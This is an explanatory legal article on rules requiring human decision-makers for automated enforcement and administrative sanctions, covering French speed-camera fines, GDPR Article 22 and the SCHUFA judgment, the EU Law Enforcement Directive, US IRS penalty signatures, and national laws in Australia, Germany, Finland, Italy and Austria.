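# Legal requirements for human decision-makers in policing and administrative sanctions

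## What human-decision rules are and what they are for

A human-decision rule is a legal requirement that a person take, confirm or be able to reverse an enforcement decision. The decision may be an arrest, a use of force or an administrative sanction, which is a penalty imposed by a public authority rather than a criminal court, such as a fine, a benefit cut or a licence suspension. Such rules were unnecessary while only people could make these decisions. Legislators began to write them in the late 1970s, as governments moved their files onto computers, and they are now common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 official texts from around the world, including statutes, bills, guidance and manuals for particular systems. Twenty of them, all statutes or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone.

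### Where a person can stand in the chain

Enforcement has five steps: detecting a breach, identifying who committed it, deciding whether and how the law applies, imposing a penalty, and using force against someone who resists or will not comply. A machine can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to people. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) uses a coarser division into surveillance, analysis and action, and points out that automating one stage creates pressure to automate the next. For example, cameras find more breaches than clerks can examine, which creates pressure to automate the examination too.

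France handles its camera speeding fines through a state agency, ANTAI, whose public guide *Understanding how road traffic offences are automatically processed* describes the steps. A roadside camera detects the speeding car and sends encrypted data to a national processing centre in Rennes, where software reads the number plate. According to ANTAI's *What does the Automated Road Traffic Enforcement Centre do?*, the software looks for the owner in three databases, covering vehicle registrations, hired cars and changes of address filed with the post office. No official acts until police and gendarmerie officers at the centre record the offence. ANTAI's guide puts this under identification, but it fits better under the third step, the decision, because an officer of the state is attesting that an offence took place.

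The penalty goes out by post or email. The Connexion's *Speeding in France*, a newspaper guide, puts the initial fine at €135 in most cases, €68 for drivers less than 19 km/h over the limit on faster roads, and up to €1,500 for those more than 50 km/h over. Payment counts as an admission and closes the file, so a motorist who pays has had one official in the case, the recording officer, and never meets that person. A motorist who disputes the offence must first put down a deposit. The appeal then reaches a public prosecution officer, who can drop the case or take it to the local police court, where a judge convicts or acquits. (France treats speeding as a minor criminal offence, hence the prosecutor. Some other countries fine drivers administratively, and the chain looks much the same.)

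Force is involved only when somebody stops the car. At a roadside check, one police officer can handle most steps of the case, including showing the driver the evidence and demanding payment on the spot. The Connexion's *How to contest incorrect speeding fines in France* explains that in some cases the driver may also lose the car for 24 hours while the prosecutor's office considers the matter.

ANTAI's *Rapport d’activité 2024* (2025) counts more than 20.9 million camera offence files, or about 57,000 a day, and 14.1 million initial notices in one year, all handled through Rennes. In an answer to a parliamentary question, published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government called the system "fully automated" but also described the police officers who staff it. Both descriptions can be defended, and which is more accurate depends on how long an officer looks at each file and what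 happens when the officer doubts it.

### Decision support, sole automation and the loop

Lawyers distinguish decision support, in which software scores, flags or recommends while a person formally decides, from solely automated decisions, which have legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

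*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a study of the 1995 EU directive that spread these rules across Europe, treats a decision formally made by an official as solely automated if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became final. On that reading, the officers in Rennes make a legal difference only if they actually examine the files. Hartzog and colleagues describe a red-light camera system in which software handles every step from detecting the violation to mailing the citation, and an official makes a cursory inspection to limit errors. The effect of these rules depends on questions such as whether that inspection is enough to make the software's role decision support.

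A second pair of terms concerns timing. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a person on the loop can only interrupt actions that the machine starts. The practical test is whether the fine still goes out if the person does nothing, which it does only when the person is on the loop. The recording officers in Rennes are in the loop, at least on paper. A supervisor who watched notices go out and could stop the run would be on the loop. The prosecution officer fits neither description well, because that officer acts after the notice has gone out and only if the motorist appeals.

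Writers define "human in the loop" differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would call "on the loop". They deliberately include people who have no real chance of doing the job, because laws often put such people in the loop.

### Four purposes

Lawmakers seldom explain why they require a human decision-maker. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a regulator might want that person to fill, from correcting mistakes to saving jobs, and note that some have nothing to do with accuracy. Where the state punishes or coerces, most arguments for requiring a human rely on four purposes.

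The most obvious purpose of these rules is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues split this into three tasks: correcting a result that is factually wrong, adjusting one that is right in general but wrong for this person, and countering a bias in the system. In an example of the first from the French fines, The Connexion reports that a driver proved in court that he had not been on the road on the day a camera supposedly photographed him. The judge corrected a mistake that officers had apparently missed earlier in the process. The same article mentions a human error, in which police mistook a man's hearing aid for a hands-free device and he contested the fine. A human reviewer helps only if they are better than the machine at noticing the machine's mistakes, and Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot perform this kind of oversight reliably.

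Respect for the person judged is a reason to require a human decision-maker even if the machine never erred. When the European Commission proposed its data protection directive in 1990, it argued that people have an interest in taking part in important decisions about them, and that they cannot do so when an institution decides on their "data shadow" alone. Crootof and colleagues separate a strong form of this argument from a weak one. In the strong form, judgement by a machine is degrading in itself, so only a human judge will do. In the weak form, a human judge is valuable for doing things such as listening to an explanation or weighing unusual circumstances, so a machine that could do those things well might be allowed to decide. Some scholars reject the strong form outright. Crootof and colleagues cite the law professor Tal Zarsky, who has called it "neo-Luddite".

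Somebody should also have to answer for a wrong fine. In 1992 the Commission worried that computer output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so that officials rely on it too heavily and abdicate their own responsibility. (Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence automation bias.) Naming a responsible person is supposed to prevent this, but it can also lead to unfair blame. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer with the power, information, judgement and time to decide may fairly take the blame, but they warn that reviewers who have none of these serve as a "moral crumple zone". M.C. Elish adapted this term from car design to describe how the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who built or bought it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures of human oversight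 are outside the overseer's control and that UK and EU law should stop making scapegoats of overseers.

The remaining purpose, which has the thinnest literature of the four, is to keep officials able to refuse. Refusal is not among Crootof and colleagues' nine roles; the closest is "friction", the use of human slowness to hold a system back. Hartzog and colleagues come closer, arguing that legislators wrote many laws on the assumption of leniency and patchy enforcement, so a machine that applied them perfectly would produce results nobody had voted for. To conserve inefficiency, they propose that an agency that automates one stage should deliberately keep people, who are slow and unpredictable, in another. They add that societies have sometimes needed lawbreakers, and cite Thoreau and Martin Luther King. Ferguson (2022), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, starts from the fear of a tyrannical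 government and would allow new police surveillance technology only within a system of structural checks. Both works support the general idea that enforcement should not become too easy for whoever holds power, but neither focuses mainly on officials who refuse.

A serious objection to this purpose is that an official who can refuse an unjust order can also refuse a just one, or go easy on friends. Green describes a long-standing unease about biased or arbitrary treatment by unelected officials, and names it as one of the reasons governments buy algorithms. The four purposes can therefore conflict. For example, a reviewer chosen and trained for consistency may catch more errors but be less likely ever to refuse an order.

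### The individual and the collective veto

The human veto is the practical ability of officials to stop enforcement by refusing to take part. An individual veto is one official stopping one case, as when an officer in Rennes sees from a photograph that a car was pulling over for an ambulance and declines to record the offence. A collective veto is refusal by many officials across many cases, such as police refusing to clear a square or clerks refusing to process a new penalty. Discretion is the legal freedom to choose whether or how to act once the facts are established. Clerks without discretion still hold a collective veto if enforcement cannot proceed without their work.

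A rule can protect one veto without protecting the other. If France removed the recording officers but kept the appeal, every motorist who objected would still reach a person able to cancel the fine, so the individual veto would survive for those who asked. The collective veto would nearly disappear, because notices would keep leaving Rennes and most recipients would presumably pay. If the prosecution officers refused to handle appeals, the result would be a backlog, unless the law cancelled every fine that nobody reviewed in time. If the law instead required officers to release each day's batch of notices without opening the files, it would protect only the collective veto. The officers could stop the fines by staying at home, but nobody would review any motorist's case.

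The number of people who hold this power also matters. With one processing centre for the whole country, a fairly small group could halt millions of fines by refusing, but a determined government would only have to replace that group. Roadside policing spreads the same power over many more people, which makes a general refusal harder both to organise and to break. The number of French camera notices fell by about 15% in 2024. ANTAI attributes most of the drop to cameras being out of service because of maintenance problems, in a year when vandalism also stayed high. A legal requirement for a human signature does little to determine who could stop such a system in practice, and whether the veto can last as machines take over more of the process is a separate question.

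### The parts of a rule

Every human-decision rule has six parts, even if some are unwritten. The trigger determines which decisions the rule covers. The decision-maker is the person who must act, who may be any employee, a sworn officer or a judge. The standard of review is what that person must do, which ranges from adding a signature to examining the evidence afresh. Exceptions exclude some decisions that the rule would otherwise cover. The remedy is the consequence of a breach. The decision may be void, the victim may get compensation, or nothing may happen. The procedure for changing the rule determines how long the other five parts will last if a government wants to remove them. A constitutional guarantee is usually much harder to change than an agency's own policy, which the agency can rewrite quickly.

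### From the French law of 1978 to the directive of 1995

The data protection branch of these rules began in France. The final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which became law on 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involves an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that gives a profile of the person or their personality. Administrative and private decisions of that kind could use such processing, but not as their only basis. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results an authority or company holds against them. Article 2 did not specify who the human decision-maker should be or how thorough that person's review had to be.

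Few countries followed France before the EU acted, and Bygrave finds similar provisions only in the first Spanish and Portuguese data protection laws. The Commission's 1990 draft directive copied the French sentence on administrative and private decisions almost unchanged but left out the stricter one for courts. In the bill that later brought the directive into French law, available on the Assemblée nationale's site, the government wrote that France had largely inspired the directive.

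Article 15 of the directive, as adopted in 1995, gave every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Bygrave breaks its trigger into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- there is a decision;
- it has legal effects for the person or affects them significantly;
- its sole basis is automated processing of data;
- the purpose of that processing is to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

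Bygrave compares the right to a house of cards because it disappears if any one condition fails. The fourth condition fails easily. In Bygrave's example, software that judges creditworthiness from a payment history evaluates a person's character, but a bank machine that refuses cash because the account is empty does not. By the same reasoning, a camera that measures speed and reads a number plate probably fell outside both Article 15 and the French Article 2, because it builds no profile of the driver.

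The exceptions were also wide. A contract could justify an automated decision if the person got what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. A law could also justify one if it laid down its own safeguards, so a parliament could authorise automated penalties by statute. Member states could choose the form of the rule. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway, which is outside the EU but passed a matching law, gave people a right that they had to invoke. Bygrave reads the directive as requiring the organisation only to review the criteria behind the decision critically after a successful objection, not to change them.

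Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has since replaced Article 15. In France, the 1978 wording lasted, though ordinary legislation could rework it. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which deputies adopted that April, moved the flat ban for courts almost word for word into a new article and prohibited basing other decisions with legal or significant effects on automated profiling alone. Another 2018 amendment, also on the Assemblée nationale's site, proposed a list of exceptions to the general rule, including individual administrative decisions.

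## When a decision counts as automated under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to Eduverse's legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*, Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced its version. Whether the article covers a fine, a withheld payment or a police stop depends on several tests applied in order.

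### The tests in Article 22

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest authority on EU law, set out three tests in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health, reliability or movements.

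The 1995 rule also required that the processing evaluate personal aspects, which probably excluded speed cameras. Article 22 mentions profiling only as something that automated processing includes, so a fine issued by a machine that measures speed is more likely to count as an automated decision than it was under the 1995 rule. This is open to argument, because recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects", and the CJEU relied on that recital when it described the risks the article addresses.

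The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 includes "a measure" in the term and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a payment freeze can qualify even if the authority regards it as provisional. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The word "solely" matters most to public bodies, because the article does not apply when an official has a meaningful part in the decision.

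A fine or the loss of a benefit has legal effects, but it is less clear which other effects count as "similarly significant". In 2025 an Austrian court asked the CJEU whether an online shop makes an Article 22 decision when its system automatically refuses to let a customer pay by instalments because of a credit rating (MLex, *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR*, 2025).

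A decision that meets all the tests is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the controller (the body that decides why and how the data are used) relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

When a law authorises automated decisions, Article 22 lets the legislature choose the "suitable measures". The CJEU narrowed that freedom by relying on recital 71 to require the same three rights, along with duties to use sound statistics, keep errors down and prevent discrimination. The law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and data minimisation. Under any of the exceptions, a decision may be based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, only if there are safeguards and either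 explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

Only the exception for decisions authorised by law is of much use to a state that wants to punish people, since a fine is not a contract and few people would freely consent to one. Recital 71 expressly mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes that such a law may serve. A parliament can therefore allow machines to issue penalties if it passes a statute with adequate safeguards. An official then becomes involved only after the decision, and only for people who ask, which leaves little of the collective veto.

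### A right or a prohibition

Article 22 can be read as a right or as a prohibition, the same ambiguity that led Belgium and Norway to enact its predecessor differently. If it is only a right, an authority may automate decisions until somebody objects, but if it is a prohibition, the authority needs an exception before it starts.

The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right to object, since it says "right". The parallel directive for the police, which the EU adopted on the same day in April 2016, uses the word "prohibited", so the legislators could have used it in Article 22 too. The structure of Article 22 favours reading it as a prohibition. An exception for explicit consent would have little purpose if every automated decision were already lawful until the person objected.

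The CJEU settled in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle" and that nobody needs to invoke a breach individually. The court gave little reasoning beyond a reference to its Advocate General, who proposes a solution to the judges. The ruling still makes a large practical difference, because someone whose payment has stopped often does not know that software stopped it and so would never have objected.

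### When a score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the erasure of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

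The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit scoring was itself an automated decision, provided that the third party receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. It accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is low. The CJEU was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

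This reasoning shifts the question of human involvement to an earlier stage, when the score is produced. The judges focused on the score, which nobody disputed was automated, and treated the bank's reliance on it as evidence of a significant effect. They did not examine how carefully a bank employee had considered the application. After SCHUFA, an organisation can no longer avoid Article 22 merely by having a person formally make the final decision.

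National courts must decide how much reliance counts as "strong", and German courts have differed. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 judgment in which the Bamberg regional court inferred the score's determining role from its commercial use and from letters written by banks. The score did not have to be the only reason for a refusal. In July 2025 the Munich appeal court was stricter, holding in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (OLG München, 2025) that a claimant who wants an injunction against automated scoring must show a decision that rested decisively on the score. This is hard to show because the bank usually holds the evidence.

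### What the controller must explain

An Austrian case shows how little a person may learn without a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had failed to explain itself properly, and that decision became final. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused on the ground that the agency had already done enough.

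In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), the court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The court linked this duty to Article 22, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision they do not understand.

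Trade secrets do not automatically override the right of access. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. National law may not, as Austrian law did, exclude access as a general rule whenever a business secret is at stake.

The right is much weaker where Article 22 does not apply. In *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (LG München II, 2025), a regional court in Bavaria held that a person has no claim to the logic of a scoring algorithm without an automated decision. An authority that can show meaningful human involvement may avoid both the prohibition and the duty to explain, so it has a strong reason to describe its software as decision support.

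### Police work and the Law Enforcement Directive

Most police work falls under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR. The directive covers personal data that competent authorities process to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences, to carry out criminal penalties or to protect public security. A competent authority can be any body that the law entrusts with such powers. When such a body does other work, such as managing its own staff, the GDPR generally applies.

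Some institutions therefore fall on both sides of the boundary. France treats web data mining for its tax authorities as falling under the directive, according to *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, 2026), a study for the campaign network European Digital Rights. French speed-camera fines presumably fall under it too, because speeding is a criminal offence in France.

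Article 11 of the directive is the counterpart of Article 22.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Applies directly in member states | Member states must write it into national law |
| Form | A right, which the CJEU reads as a prohibition | A prohibition |
| Basis of the decision | Solely automated processing, including profiling | The same |
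| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal effect, or a significant effect |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | Authorising law |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give a view and to contest | Human intervention |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, with safeguards | Suitable safeguards |
| Discriminatory profiling | No separate clause | Banned where it discriminates on the basis of sensitive data |

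Article 11 has no exceptions for contract or consent, which makes it look stricter in places, but those exceptions matter little in policing, and the state itself controls the remaining one. Its minimum safeguard is also weaker. The directive partly makes up for Article 11's looser wording on sensitive data through Article 10, which lets authorities process such data only where strictly necessary. In March 2026 the CJEU applied the directive to a French case and ruled that plausible suspicion of an offence does not by itself justify collecting biometric data, according to Agence Europe's *Existence of plausible suspicions of a criminal offence is not sufficient*.

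The GDPR and the directive differ most in the information they entitle people to. The GDPR requires controllers to disclose that an automated decision exists and to give meaningful information about its logic. The information a person can obtain under Article 14 of the directive includes the purposes of the processing and the data themselves, but not the logic. Member states may restrict even this access, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues found overly broad or additional grounds for restriction in all five countries they studied: Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia.

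Their research, done mostly in 2023 and 2024, also found that Article 11 had not noticeably affected AI-supported data analysis by the German police. German authorities maintain that the software only supports and prepares human decisions. The study suggests that SCHUFA may weaken this position, and both Article 11 and Article 22 of the GDPR, which SCHUFA interpreted, refer to decisions based solely on automated processing.

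SCHUFA is a weaker precedent for a police force that runs its own software. The CJEU was worried that the credit agency would not have to explain the score and that the bank would be unable to. That problem does not arise when the same organisation produces the result and acts on it. The directive also does not list the right that the CJEU wanted to protect, which is the right to information about the logic involved. A court could still extend SCHUFA to the police, on the ground that an officer who follows nearly every alert adds as little to the decision as a bank that follows nearly every score.

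### One risk score under both laws

Suppose software gives a self-employed haulier a fraud risk score of 90 out of 100. The tax office uses the score to hold back her VAT refund. It also passes the score to the police, who put her van on a watch list, so that a roadside camera alerts the nearest patrol when she drives past.

The GDPR applies to the tax refund as long as the tax office is administering tax rather than investigating a crime. Withholding the refund is a decision, and it has legal effects if the law entitles the taxpayer to payment by a certain date. If the software imposes the hold by itself, the decision is solely automated. If a clerk confirms each hold but almost never departs from the software's score, the taxpayer has a good argument under SCHUFA that the score is already the decision.

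The tax office then needs a statute that authorises it to decide automatically. A general power to check refunds may be too vague. In SCHUFA, the Wiesbaden court doubted that a German provision was sufficient, since it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. Without an adequate statute, the hold is unlawful even if the haulier never complains. If there is one, she can have an official look at her case, give her side, contest the hold and learn how the office used her data.

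The stop comes under the national law that implements Article 11, because the police are trying to detect an offence. A legal duty to pull over is an adverse legal effect. It is harder to say whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, since an officer chose to stop the van and could have let it pass. If patrols stop nearly every vehicle on the list, the driver can argue that the alert was the real decision, but the police can answer that the officer saw the van and the traffic and used their own judgement.

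Even if she wins that argument, human intervention helps her less with the stop than with the refund. An official who reviews the hold can release the refund, but the stop will be over before anyone reviews it, and the reviewer can at most take her van off the list. She may also never learn about the score, because the police can withhold information that would endanger an investigation.

### What a person can obtain

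Neither Article 22 nor Article 11 provides that a decision in breach of it is void. A person who wants a fine annulled or a refund paid will usually have to rely on national tax, administrative or criminal law, where the breach may serve as an argument. Data protection law has its own remedies, which under the GDPR include access to the data, correction or erasure, a complaint to the regulator, a court action against the controller and compensation.

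The directive requires similar remedies against the police. Regulators must have effective powers, which can include ordering an authority to comply or banning the processing, and a person may ask a non-profit organisation to bring a complaint on their behalf. If the police refuse access, the person can have the regulator check the file, but the regulator need only reply that it has done so. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues note that the French regulator, CNIL, gives only this reply when the police object to disclosure. In October 2024 CNIL found severe violations in the national criminal records database, including a large backlog of requests, and allowed two years to correct them.

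People can in principle recover damages. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), a German regional court accepted that a feeling of powerlessness caused by opaque automated processing can count as non-material damage under the GDPR. The person must still show that the harm occurred, a burden that Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed in *VI ZR 67/23* (BGH, 2025), a case about an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA. Courts can also grant injunctions, as the Bamberg court did when it barred SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score solely by automated means.

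A complaint to the regulator is simpler than a lawsuit, and under the SCHUFA judgment a court can fully review the regulator's decision. But complaints can be very slow. OQ complained in October 2018, and PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court ruled in late 2025 that SCHUFA had to give her an individual explanation of her 85.96% score. The court ordered the Hesse commissioner to act against SCHUFA but, according to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, let the commissioner choose how.

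## Who must sign a sanction under administrative law

Data protection law regulates how an authority reaches a decision, while administrative law, which is older, regulates who may take it. A statute that creates a penalty usually gives a minister, a commissioner or the head of an agency the power to impose it, and a court can annul a penalty imposed by anyone else. Many of these clauses predate computers and came to require a human decision more or less by accident, since only a person could hold the office and use its powers.

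The official named on a sanction often has not seen the file. English courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that civil servants may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, but a person still had to make the decision. When a computer produces the decision, legislatures and courts have to settle whether it still counts as the official's act, and they have given quite different answers.

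### Rules that require an officer or a supervisor

Article 42 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in the version in force since July 2021, requires officers with an enforcement qualification to carry out penalties. There must be at least two of them unless a law provides otherwise. Under Article 41, an authority that uses cameras or other electronic monitoring equipment must put it through a legal and technical review, publish its location and check the records it produces. Records that are unchecked or fail the check cannot serve as evidence. Article 41 places the duty to check records on the authority as a whole, so it does not by itself rule out checking by software, and the argument that a person must do the checking rests on Article 42.

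US tax law has the most literal signature rule. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, enacted in 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. Congress wanted to stop examiners from threatening penalties to gain leverage in negotiations.

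The statute sets no clear deadline for the signature. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the supervisor must sign by the date the IRS issues the notice of deficiency (the letter that lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court) or files the pleading that asserts the penalty. The court reasoned that a supervisor can no longer refuse a penalty once the Tax Court has ruled, which may happen before the formal assessment. It also held that the IRS must prove approval as part of its case. Because the IRS had not done so, Chai did not have to pay the penalty. Two other appeals courts have since accepted later signatures. Treasury regulations from December 2024 stay close to *Chai* for penalties that a taxpayer can contest in the Tax Court before assessment. For other penalties, they allow approval until assessment.

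The statute requires no signature for certain common penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, or for any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied the second exemption to a penalty for understating tax that software had added without an examiner's involvement. Under the 2024 regulations, that exemption ends if the taxpayer disputes the proposed penalty and an employee considers the reply.

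So a penalty that an examiner proposes needs two people, while the same penalty from a program needs nobody unless the taxpayer writes back. That makes sense if the only danger is that examiners will use penalties to bargain. But it undermines the human veto, because the IRS can avoid the supervisor by replacing the examiner with a program. The remedy is still unusually strong, because a missing signature defeats the penalty even if the taxpayer deserved it. A breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not automatically make a decision void.

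### When a computer's output counts as an official's decision

Australia usually solves this with a deeming provision, a clause that treats one thing in law as another. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and each output counts as the head's own decision. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. Section 495B lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision in certain cases if the program was not working correctly.

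A deeming provision leaves a named official answerable in court, and the person affected can appeal as usual. It does not make a wrong decision lawful, as the Robodebt welfare debts later showed. But the official no longer has to act in each case, so there is no individual veto unless the official chooses to step in.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a clause. Pintarich had asked the tax office to waive interest on a tax debt. An officer entered details into a program that generated a letter from a template, then sent the letter without checking the text. It offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and stated that this included interest. Pintarich paid, and the tax office then claimed further interest.

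The Full Federal Court held, by two votes to one, that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion, and found that the officer had not gone through that process when the letter went out. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt because computers were now making complex decisions.

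In this case, the requirement of a human mind worked against the citizen, who had relied on an official letter. The same reasoning could help someone who receives a penalty notice that no official has considered, because under the majority's test there might be no decision to enforce. A legislature can prevent that argument by deeming such notices to be decisions of an official.

For automated decisions, Spain requires an authority to name a responsible body instead of a person who decides. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as an act carried out entirely by electronic means in which no public employee has directly taken part. The authority must designate in advance who specifies, programs, supervises and audits the system, and which body answers for it on appeal. Since 2022 the labour inspectorate has been able to issue infringement notices this way. These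 notices accuse an employer of a breach and propose a fine, which an authority still has to impose. If the employer disputes the facts in the notice, an inspector must take on the file and report on it, much as an objection brings in an official at the IRS.

Sweden's Administration Act, in force since July 2018, has the simplest rule. One official may make a decision, several may make it together, or the authority may make it automatically.

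### Fixed rules and discretion

Most of the other systems permit automation where the law dictates the result and keep a person where the authority has a choice. Germany has the clearest version. According to Ludwigs and Velling, a law modernising tax procedure introduced section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act with effect from 1 January 2017. The section, as it appears in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows fully automated administrative acts on two conditions. Another legal provision must permit them, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. (A margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether a legal standard applies, which courts review only in part. Exam grades are the standard example.)

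An authorising provision can be as short as *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a single sentence that lets public broadcasters automate their licence-fee notices and repeats the exclusion of discretion. To safeguard unusual cases, a bill published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg to bring section 35a into that state's law adds a duty, also found in the federal Act, to take account of facts that a person reports and the automatic process would have missed.

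Section 35a covers fewer sanctions than its wording suggests. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to fines for regulatory offences, which have their own statute, or to most welfare decisions. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits full automation of those welfare decisions unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not mention discretion. The sanctions that remain under section 35a include trade bans, many licence withdrawals and orders to repay a grant.

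Finland arrived at a similar rule, but started from section 118 of its constitution, which makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. A person whose rights an official has violated can demand punishment and damages. When decisions were automated, it was unclear which official was responsible. Parliament's constitutional committee raised the problem, and in 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating assessments without an adequate legal basis.

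According to Varma's *Automated decision-making*, the resulting law took effect on 1 May 2023 and gave authorities 18 months to adapt systems already in use. Hirvonen (2023) describes the bill as limited to rule-based systems. A case qualifies for automation if it involves no discretion or if officials have exercised the discretion in advance. An authority may not automate how it handles appeals made to it. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, therefore does not use learning AI for automated decisions and passes cases that need individual assessment to an official.

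The law requires an authority to adopt a formal decision to deploy each automated procedure, so that somebody is liable for the rules even though nobody decides the individual case. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes these deployment decisions. It does not count a case as automated if its software only drafts the decision and an officer handles the case. This definition does not address the familiar problem of an officer who approves every draft.

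Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, limited algorithms to non-discretionary decisions and then dropped that limit within a year. Teachers brought the cases after an algorithm assigned them to distant schools. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court accepted algorithms for standardised, large-scale procedures. It reasoned that officials exercise discretion when they write the rules, and that the software must then apply those rules without discretion. In judgment 8472 that December, the court found no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions. It required instead that the algorithm not be the sole decision-maker, so a person must be able to check, confirm or reject the result.

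Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 put much of this into statute for AI. Public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them. The rule applies whenever a public body uses AI, whether or not the body has discretion over the decision. This makes the rule harder to avoid by rewriting a penalty to remove discretion, though "support" can be read broadly.

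Austria has decided to give up a stricter rule than any of these. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, section 18(3) of the General Administrative Procedure Act had required a human to approve every formal decision. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house, passed a new section 18a that lets authorities issue written decisions entirely by fixed rules or by AI. Cornelißen reports that the upper house's consent was expected to be a formality. The government gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The same package amends the law on administrative penalties so that some on-the-spot and anonymous penalties can go out without a payment slip (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). *KI in der Verwaltung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026) reports that the digital rights group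 epicenter.works had welcomed a legal framework in principle because authorities were already using AI.

### Whether the line holds once software can weigh circumstances

Whether an authority has discretion is a poor measure of how much judgement a case needs. German trade law requires an authority to ban an "unreliable" trader if the ban is necessary to protect the public or the staff. The authority has no discretion in the legal sense, and courts review the finding in full, but someone must still assess the trader's past conduct and predict future conduct. Section 35a would let a machine do this if a statute permitted it, yet would bar a machine from deciding whether to waive a trivial sum, because that decision is discretionary.

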